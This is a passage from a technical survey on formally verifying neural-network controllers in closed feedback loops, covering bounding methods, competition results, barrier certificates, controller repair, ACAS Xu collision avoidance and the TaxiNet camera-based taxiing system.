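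Researchers could help separate the two explanations by running both versions on the same few thousand random inputs, which would let them estimate how common violations are without relying on the search. If violations were equally common in both versions but harder for the tool to find in one, that would suggest a weak search.

### Where the limits went

Many conventional controllers contain a block that clips a signal, for example to keep a motor's current within its rating. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) reports such blocks in 10 of 31 conventional controllers (32.3%) and 4 of 31 "AI-enabled" ones (12.9%). None of the 23 controllers trained by reinforcement learning had one.

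The breakdown by type makes this finding less general than it sounds. Eight of the ten conventional controllers with such blocks use PID. None of the six that use model predictive control has one, but they have little need for it because that method can limit its actions to permitted ones when computing them. The 23 reinforcement-learning models all share one standard Simulink wrapper, as Yusuf and Gaaloul acknowledge, so they are closer to one design than to 23. Four of the eight remaining AI-enabled models have limit blocks, though five of those eight use fuzzy logic, which often relies on rules that engineers wrote by hand.

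A network can also enforce a limit without a separate clipping block. If its last layer applies the function tanh, whose output is always between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 11, the controller can never command more than 11 in either direction, which is as firm a limit as clipping. A penalty in the training reward is much weaker, because it only discourages the network from exceeding a limit. According to Yusuf and Gaaloul, the literature on learned controllers describes limits mainly as penalties. These are harder to review, because a reviewer can trace a clipping block to a requirement, but a penalty adds no identifiable component to the finished model.

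Reviewers may not notice the difference. Thirteen practitioners looked at screenshots of 12 models and rated how essential each group of blocks was from 1 to 5. They gave limit-type blocks 2.5 in conventional controllers and 3.1 in AI-enabled ones, when the conventional controllers should have received the higher rating. They also gave these blocks 3.2 in the survey's one reinforcement-learning controller, which doesn't contain any. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that the participants mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. The sample was small and came from professional contacts, but safety reviewers could plausibly make the same mistake.

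### Bounding what a network can output

A proof could settle the cases where a search finds nothing. It requires a bound on the network's output for a whole set of inputs. Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The easiest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, in which the analyst replaces each number with a range and calculates with the ranges.

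If a network computes relu(*x* + 1) − relu(*x*) for an input *x* between 0 and 1, its first neuron outputs a value between 1 and 2, and its second a value between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges and gives [0, 2], but the true output is (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1 for every input. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the neurons' inputs as independent, although both receive the same *x*. An output of 0 would require *x* to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

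Inside a feedback loop, this slack can feed on itself. Suppose that a room has both a heater and a cooler, and that *s* is the difference between its temperature and the target. Every minute, a network removes half of the difference:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{relu}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{relu}(-s) = \tfrac{s}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{next}} = s - u$$

If the room starts within 1 °C of the target, it is within 0.5 °C after a minute. Interval arithmetic computes the range of *u* exactly, from −0.5 to 0.5. It then subtracts that range from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], because it allows for the room being too warm while the network heats it. Each round starts from the previous result, so the computed range grows by half every minute, although the real one shrinks by half.

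A better method keeps the output as a function of *s*. For *s* between −1 and 1, relu(*s*) always lies between the lines *s*/2 and *s*/2 + 1/2, and relu(−*s*) between −*s*/2 and −*s*/2 + 1/2. Combining these bounds gives an action within 1/4 of *s*/2. The next state is then also within 1/4 of *s*/2, so it lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is still wider than the true range, but it shrinks each round.

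This method gives a loose result because ReLU bends at zero. If the analyst treats starting states above and below the target separately, neither half contains the bend and the result is exact.

| Method | Range after 1 minute | Range after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| True behaviour | ±0.5 °C | ±0.001 °C |
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 °C | ±57.7 °C |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 °C | ±0.056 °C |
| Linear bounds, starting range split at zero | ±0.5 °C | ±0.001 °C |

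Splitting the input space into smaller regions, like using a grid of cells, takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. Splitting into cases by whether each neuron is active can give exact answers, as it did for networks that help aircraft avoid each other, but each neuron can double the number of cases.

Practical tools use several refinements of the linear idea. CROWN carries an upper and a lower linear bound through the whole network. A zonotope is a shape made from a centre and a list of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Two quantities that share a factor vary together, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of factors, so it can follow curved and non-convex sets. For the physics, tools often use Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval wide enough to contain the error.

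### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests how well these methods work on whole feedback loops. Its category for neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks.

All four tools verified a neural-network adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons each, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. In the test scenario, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 s. The proof covers only five seconds, starting from gaps of 79 to 100 m and speeds known to within 0.2 m/s, so it is a much weaker result than the hand-derived braking rule.

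The table gives the time that three of the tools needed on this benchmark and several harder ones.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, controller trained on sets | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | no proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67.3 s | 824.7 s |
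| Quadrotor drone | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | no proof |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 227.2 s, smaller starting set | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The two navigation controllers do the same job and have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but their training differed. One learned from individual states, as is standard, while the other learned from whole sets of states, which made its output less sensitive to small changes in the input. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the standard one. So the number of neurons alone does not determine how hard a controller is to verify, and developers can train controllers in ways that make verification easier.

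The failures mostly come from accumulated slack. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time", and the benchmark remained unsolved for another year. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. CORA's proof for the cart and pole also needed a smaller starting set, with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves 2.6% of the four-dimensional volume. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 s over 10 s, so the analysis covers 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control.

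Some requirements were false. Three of the tools found a concrete run in which a learned aeroplane controller leaves its permitted region. For a single pendulum, the result depended on timing. The same three tools proved the requirement for a network that acts every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the same network as acting continuously, and it found a run that breaks the requirement.

These networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Karsai's group verified a far larger image classifier, but that proof involved no loop in which the slack could build up. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tools solved essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025 and improved mainly in speed.

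### Learning the invariant too

Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds of simulated time, whereas an invariant holds indefinitely. An easy invariant for the room with the heater and cooler is that the temperature stays within 1 °C of the target. Linear bounds show that every start in this range leads to a temperature within 0.75 °C of the target, so the room never leaves the range. The proof takes a single round of analysis, so slack in the bounds doesn't accumulate. Interval arithmetic can't prove this invariant because it only gives a bound of 1.5 °C.

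In harder systems, no simple box is invariant, so engineers need to find a better shape. They found the braking margin by algebra, but researchers now also train networks to look for functions that play the same role. There are two main kinds. A *Lyapunov function* shows that the system settles at the target. It gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after each step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. A *barrier certificate* shows that the system never enters an unsafe state, by separating the states it can reach from the unsafe ones.

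He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, start from a standard version of the barrier for systems where the controller can still choose its action. Let *h*(*x*) be positive exactly when state *x* is unsafe, and let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that follows if the controller takes action *u*. A function *B* is a *control barrier function* if, for some β between 0 and 1,

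$$h(x) \le B(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{u} B\big(f(x,u)\big) \le \beta\, B(x)$$

The first condition means that every state where *B* is zero or less is safe. The second means that a controller in such a state always has an action that keeps *B* at zero or less. In the braking example, *h* can be the negative of the gap and *B* the negative of the margin. Both conditions then hold with β equal to 1, because the margin is never larger than the gap and braking never reduces the margin.

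Using this function to filter a controller's actions requires a model of the physics, since the filter has to predict the next state. He and colleagues avoid that by learning a function *Q* of the state and the action together. They need only recorded examples of a state, an action and the state *x′* that followed, and they train *Q* towards the equation

$$Q(x,u) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min_{u'} Q(x',u')\Big\}$$

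The smallest solution is the worst value of *h* the system will reach if it takes action *u* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If this value is zero or less, the action is safe.

A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. He and colleagues state that when they learn *Q* by reinforcement learning, the error has no guaranteed bound, so the method offers no formal safety guarantee. Their alternative starts from an expert controller already known to be safe and tightens the constraints during training to leave room for mistakes. It guarantees that the original constraints are met as long as the learning error stays within a known bound. That bound must hold over the whole region, and a good fit to the recorded examples does not prove that it does.

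The most direct way to check a learned certificate is to bound it with the same methods that bound a controller. The check covers one step instead of 500, which keeps the slack small. But it has to hold everywhere in the proposed safe set rather than in a small starting box, and bound both the certificate's network and the controller's.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to work out how to repair a defective network, instead of just retraining it. The mistake that leads to a collision may lie many steps earlier. Blocking the last action before the collision would not help, because by then the car may be going too fast to stop.

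Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. It computes the reachable set forwards until some part becomes unsafe, then looks for a different action that would have kept that part safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows a safe continuation one step longer, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a single assignment of actions that fixes all the failures while staying close to the original controller. The method then recomputes the reachable set from the earliest step that the changes affect.

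Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe in the model, either for a fixed number of steps or for ever. ReachECO may also stop without finding a repair. An exhaustive search will find a repair whenever one exists that the method's over-approximation can show to be safe, but it takes too long for large sets of actions.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on cruise control behind a car that travels at a constant speed. Here too, the braking margin marks the exact boundary of the states that can avoid a collision. Given this boundary, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 2 s each, changing 8.2% of their decisions on average. Retraining the same type of controller on the failures that a verifier found took 25 s and changed 96.9%. Given only the requirement that the cars must not touch, ReachECO took 19 s and changed 12.6%, mostly close to the boundary.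 In both settings it proved safety for unlimited time. A different retraining method that also lacked the boundary never produced a controller that passed all its safety tests.

ReachECO also produced safe controllers for the spacecraft docking problem, which the competition tools could not solve. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. These results don't solve the competition's benchmark, because Kresse and colleagues trained their own special type of controller, which is easier to analyse than an ordinary network.

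In a third test, with a small car, the original controller had behaved safely in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs rarely visited some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the danger there was real but rare or existed only in the over-approximation, but the repair is sufficient for a proof in either case. All three test systems have only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining problem.

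## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as neural networks

Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft allows a closer comparison of conventional and learned controllers than the examples in the previous section, because researchers trained neural networks to copy an existing table of decisions. The earlier learned controllers were trained to do the same job as the conventional ones, but they were separate designs.

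ACAS X is a newer alternative to TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft carry to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes seven inputs about the drone it protects and a nearby aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance between them
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
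- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone need not turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The previous advisory is memory, like the thermostat's heater setting. If both aircraft hold their speed and the intruder flies straight, these seven quantities are the whole state, whether a table or a set of frozen networks picks the advisory.

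### Computing and checking the table

Engineers did not write the table's entries one by one. They wrote a model of how two aircraft may move and assigned costs to bad outcomes, such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. A program then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, to give each advisory *a* in each state *s* a score. In its simplest form, the calculation is

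$$\text{score}(s,a) = \text{cost}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} \text{score}(s',a')$$

Here *P* is the probability that state *s′* follows. The score is the immediate cost plus the expected later cost, assuming the best advisory at every later step. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The real calculation also allows for uncertainty about the state.

The resulting table takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). If each score takes four bytes, the table has room for about 100 million states with five scores each. A program that checks a million states a second could check the whole table against a requirement in under two minutes.

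Finding a requirement that guarantees safety is harder. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, including Platzer, analysed an ACAS X table using methods for hybrid systems. They looked for regions of inputs in which no collision can occur, and compared the table's advisories with them. These regions serve the same purpose as the braking margin. Someone derives a formula once, and a program can then test each table entry against it. Engineers can examine any entry whose advisory falls outside its safe region.

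### From the table to 45 networks

Computers certified for aircraft may not have 2 GB available for the table, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and outputs five scores. Each has 13,305 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. The 45 networks take up less than 3 MB, roughly a thousandth of the size of the table.

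The table has scores only at certain points, while a network also gives scores everywhere in between, where nobody computed what they should be. Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes perform better than the table because they cover these points. They add that engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but that such tests can't rule out errors between the tested points.

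Goodloe gives ACAS Xu as an example of a learned system with a usable specification. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down properties to check the networks against, using tests, proofs or monitors.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex was the first tool to prove properties of networks as large as these. To prove that a score never exceeds some limit in a region of inputs, it searches the region for an input that pushes the score above the limit. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

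A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. If the analyst knows which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear function, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities, can answer the question quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Reluplex avoids most of the patterns by postponing the choice. It treats each neuron's input and output as two separate variables, which may disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. Suppose a network computes relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*), and the question is whether its output can be between 0.5 and 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The search goes like this:

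1. All variables start at zero. The output has to be at least 0.5, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. The first neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which ReLU does not allow. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's input becomes −0.5. Its output is still zero, as it should be.

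All the conditions now hold, so *x* = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without guessing whether any neuron was on or off.

Suppose instead that we want to know whether the output can reach 1.5. For *x* between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input is never positive, so that neuron contributes nothing, and the first neuron contributes at most 1. These bounds prove, without any guessing, that the output stays below 1.5.

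Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled the rest. When a case leads to a contradiction, the tool identifies the split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. In a test of eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each one in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

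### Ten properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues then checked ten more realistic properties. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
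| 3. and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, in two kinds of encounter, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

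The other three properties concerned consistent behaviour in a particular region, and Reluplex proved each for one network. The 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than 10⁹⁰.

The two violations had different explanations. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the developers decided that the networks were fine and that the property, though it sounded desirable, was not a requirement. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away.

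### The same questions in 2025

These networks have since become a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. The 2025 competition used 186 questions about them, covering properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 for one network each. The tools had 116 seconds per question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven tools answered every question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. In the original verification, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

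Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark, since developers have had years to tune their tools to it. But the leading tools also handle much larger networks. Most combine the linear bounds described in the previous section with case splitting, and run many cases in parallel on graphics processors. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered all 18 questions about VGG16, the image classifier that Karsai's group also analysed. It answered 129 of 200 questions about smaller image classifiers, from a set that excluded the easiest cases. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

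### Why these properties do not prevent collisions

All ten properties are open-loop, so they say nothing about where the two aircraft will be a minute later.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives an example in which the networks respond at once and the aircraft still collide. A drone flies at 140 ft/s (154 km/h) and an intruder approaches at 1,113 ft/s (1,221 km/h). The system becomes active when the distance falls to 60,760 ft (18.5 km). At the first reading within that range, the network advises a right turn. Every advisory for the next 56 seconds is also a right turn, and the drone turns through 102 degrees. At the end, the aircraft are 309 ft apart.

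A property like "the system commands a turn when the intruder is on a collision course" would hold at every step of this encounter. But the drone is too slow to get out of the way by turning. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an extra advisory that forbids turning might help.

In another example, the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the drone flies at 114 ft/s. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,300 ft apart. Instead, the system commands right turns for 54 seconds, and the drone flies back into the intruder's path. The final distance is 254 ft. A simulation study might miss this problem because such studies usually compare the total number of collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions can score well on that measure even if it causes a few new ones.

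Tools like these can still prove a closed-loop property through an invariant, which requires analyzing only a single step. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of learned safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the physics, the controller and the certificate into one large network, so a proof about the network's output shows that the safe set is invariant. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving the property in six and refuting it in the other six. Using this approach for ACAS Xu would require finding a suitable certificate.

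### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran took a different route, which needs no certificate and does not look inside the networks. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft fly at constant speed.
- The intruder flies straight.

A real system would have to handle much more than these conditions, but it should at least be safe under them. An encounter counts as a collision here if the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally when no vertical separation remains.

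They then changed the system slightly by rounding the state before it reaches the network, a step called *state quantization*. With steps of 500 ft for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading, all states in the same grid cell produce the same network input and therefore the same advisory. The analyst needs to run the network only once per cell to find out what the system does anywhere in it.

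The analysis starts from collisions and works back in time. It first divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, which is the product of 4 divisions for relative position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the drone's heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or approaching vertically.

For each set, suppose that the last advisory was a strong right turn. At a fixed turn rate, the equations of motion are linear, so the analyst can calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier:

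$$s_{t-1} = e^{-A}\, s_t$$

The matrix *A* depends only on the turn rate. The earlier states might fall into nine cells of the grid. The analyst runs the network on all nine and might find that it commands a strong right turn in only eight. The ninth cell cannot have led to this collision, so the analyst discards it and repeats the process from the other eight.

If a trail ends because no cell produces the required advisory, this collision cannot happen. If it leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, there is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision. The analysis is exact for the rounded system, so unlike an over-approximation it produces no false alarms for that system. Bak and Tran then replay the path in the original system, without rounding. If the collision doesn't occur there, they repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

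Working backwards from collisions saves computation because they occupy a tiny part of the state space and many backward paths end early. Bak and Tran also proved that repeatedly refining the grid will eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original system.

### Collisions, and a proof at high speed

The table shows the main results. Bak and Tran ran the analysis on a server with 128 virtual processors.

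| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Grid steps | Sets of collisions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 500 ft, 100 ft/s, 1.5° | 1,267,200 | Collisions, also in the original system | Usually under a minute |
| 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 250 ft, 50 ft/s, 1.5° | 3.7 million | Rounded system safe | 32 minutes |
| 200 ft/s | 185 ft/s | 250 ft, 1.5° | 38,400 | Rounded system safe | 61 seconds |

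The proof for a range of speeds covers only drones flying near the speed of sound. When Bak and Tran lowered the drone's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found another collision in the original system, with the drone at 964 ft/s.

Another gap is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in 0.42 s. The analysis considers every starting position, so it would often catch a slightly shifted version of the same encounter, but the proof covers only the one-second instants. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend it to continuous time.

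Bak and Tran suspect that a jump in the controller's input caused one collision. A slow intruder, flying at 390 ft/s, passes directly behind the drone, and the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees although the aircraft have barely moved. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, and the aircraft collide 17 seconds later. An engineer could avoid this jump by representing the angle with its sine and cosine.

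It is less clear that the conversion to neural networks made the system unsafe, because Bak and Tran did not run the original table on these encounters. The drone that turned as soon as it could and was still too slow might well have collided under the table's advice too. They also tested an early prototype, so the results do not apply to later versions of ACAS Xu.

Random simulation would have found some of the problems. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each for aircraft at the same altitude, with an average of 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. Most involved a slow drone (133 ft/s on average) and a fast intruder (998 ft/s on average), though the paper's text reverses these roles. No intruder slower than 928 ft/s caused a collision in any of the 150 million encounters, so random simulation would have missed the case at 390 ft/s. For aircraft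 approaching vertically, there were only 0.07 collisions per batch on average.

### Few inputs, any number of neurons

A grid covering the system's full range at the coarser steps has about 1.5 billion cells per network. A computer can run a small network on all of them, and the backward search needs only a fraction. The number of cells depends on the five inputs and the size of the steps, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would take about a thousand times as long to run on each cell but would not add any cells. For Reluplex, by contrast, every extra neuron can double the number of cases.

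Rounding the inputs makes enumeration practical again, after it had seemed hopeless when continuous functions replaced the table. Bak and Tran note that the rounded system behaves like a large lookup table. Storing its advisories at one byte each would take over 7 GB, even if the table covered only aircraft at the same altitude, but the networks can compute any entry from less than 3 MB of parameters. The method works for any type of network, and perhaps for other kinds of machine learning.

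Bak and Tran's analysis took much less processor time than an earlier study of a simpler problem. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer analysed a simplified collision avoidance system with smaller networks and with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s. Their forward analysis took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's analysis took 61 seconds on 128 processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours.

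The system used on the aircraft has to include the rounding, since a proof about the rounded system does not apply to the original. Rounding may also make the advisories slightly worse, because the network no longer responds to small differences in its inputs. The approach also depends on having few inputs. A sixth input with 100 possible values would raise the count to 150 billion cells, and a camera image has far too many inputs for this method.

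### Proofs about real numbers, and computers that round

Most proofs about neural networks treat the calculation as exact, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of terms, and different processors may add them in different orders. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, the resulting difference in rounding could change which one the system issues.

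This creates two problems. The verification tool may make rounding errors, and the network in the aircraft may not compute quite the same function as the one in the proof. Reluplex is open to rounding errors because it avoids exact arithmetic, which would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one millionth. They state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee their correctness. In 2020 Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that such numerical errors can be exploited to make a verifier give a wrong answer.

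At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier competitions. So they scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to one millionth. Accepting these near misses moved the tool NNV from first place to last on a benchmark of image classifiers, because 19 of its 190 claimed proofs then counted as wrong. NNV can use a probabilistic method for large networks, so those claims may not have been strict proofs. The counterexamples that changed between machines show that hardware can affect the result close to a threshold, but they do not show a proven system failing in service.

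Ordinary bugs in the verification tools may be a bigger threat. Another benchmark in the competition consists of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, and both scored points for them. The organisers are considering using known answers in future competitions, and in the longer term want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

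Engineers can handle rounding much as the braking rule handles sensor errors. If they can show that rounding changes a score by at most some amount, they can prove the property with a margin larger than that. For a system with rounded inputs, they could check more directly by running every relevant cell again on the aircraft's own computer and comparing the advisories, since the analysis already runs the actual program instead of reasoning about an idealised version. The backward calculation of the aircraft's motion would still need a margin for rounding errors.

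## Steering an aircraft on the ground from a camera image

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the runway, and a frozen neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written control law turns these estimates into a steering angle. At a constant taxiing speed, the distance and angle also make up the physical state, so this system has a smaller state space than ACAS Xu.

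The input, however, is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, which takes 216,000 numbers to describe. Researchers often study a reduced version with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. If each pixel can take 256 shades, there are still 256¹²⁸ possible images, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Even dividing each pixel's range in half gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells, and a computer checking a million cells a second would need about 10²⁵ years to check them all.

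The bounding methods from earlier sections don't need a grid, but they need a defined set of inputs. To prove that "within 8 m of the centreline" is an invariant, engineers have to bound the steering angle at each position for every image the camera could produce there. If they allow all 10³⁰⁸ images, the proof will almost certainly fail, because most of those images are noise and the network's estimate for some of them will be badly wrong. If they allow only images of runways, they need a formula that separates these from all other images, and nobody knows how to write one. An invariant over the pixels themselves doesn't help either, because the next image depends on the aircraft's movement, the light and the dirt on the lens, which the current pixels don't determine.

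Engineers can easily define the set of images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses perturbations of this kind and shows that a simulated taxiing aircraft breaks its safety constraints when an attacker slightly alters what it observes, unless a safety filter intervenes. But a shadow or skid mark changes some pixels a lot, so the resulting image falls outside such a set. For simple scenes, engineers can use geometry to calculate the image from the aircraft's position, and researchers are still developing this approach, for example in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026). For a real runway in changing weather, engineers have no such formula and need a substitute.

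### Searching for failures in a simulator

One substitute is a flight simulator, which can draw the runway under any conditions it models. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched six parameters instead of the pixels: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The tests started up to 8 m from the centreline, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

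In more than 4,000 random runs with TaxiNet, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so errors in the estimates caused all the failures.

Plotting the results against each parameter revealed several causes of poor performance. The network did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also steered the aircraft off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the usual markings were missing. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. They turned shadows off in the simulator, and the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

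They then retrained the network on new simulated images, using the same number as before.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, from evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images from near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on more examples of a failure did not always help. When Fremont and colleagues continued training the version with an 82% success rate, adding 20% more images that all showed the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%. Adding the same number of images from random conditions instead raised it from 82% to 85%.

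Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype and say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. The search also covered only one simulated runway. With 4,000 runs, chance could shift the 55.2% by about 1.5 percentage points. The choice of conditions matters much more, because a test with more early mornings would have given a lower figure.

### A generator in place of the camera

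To get a proof, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network, the generator, which they trained on 10,000 simulated images. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The generator takes the aircraft's distance and angle and two latent variables, which represent everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. It outputs an 8 by 16 image. Joining the generator to the network that reads the image gives one network with four inputs instead of 128.

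The set of images now has a definition, which is everything the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues divided the two-dimensional state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and used a verification tool to find the lowest and highest possible steering angle in each. Their control law is

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

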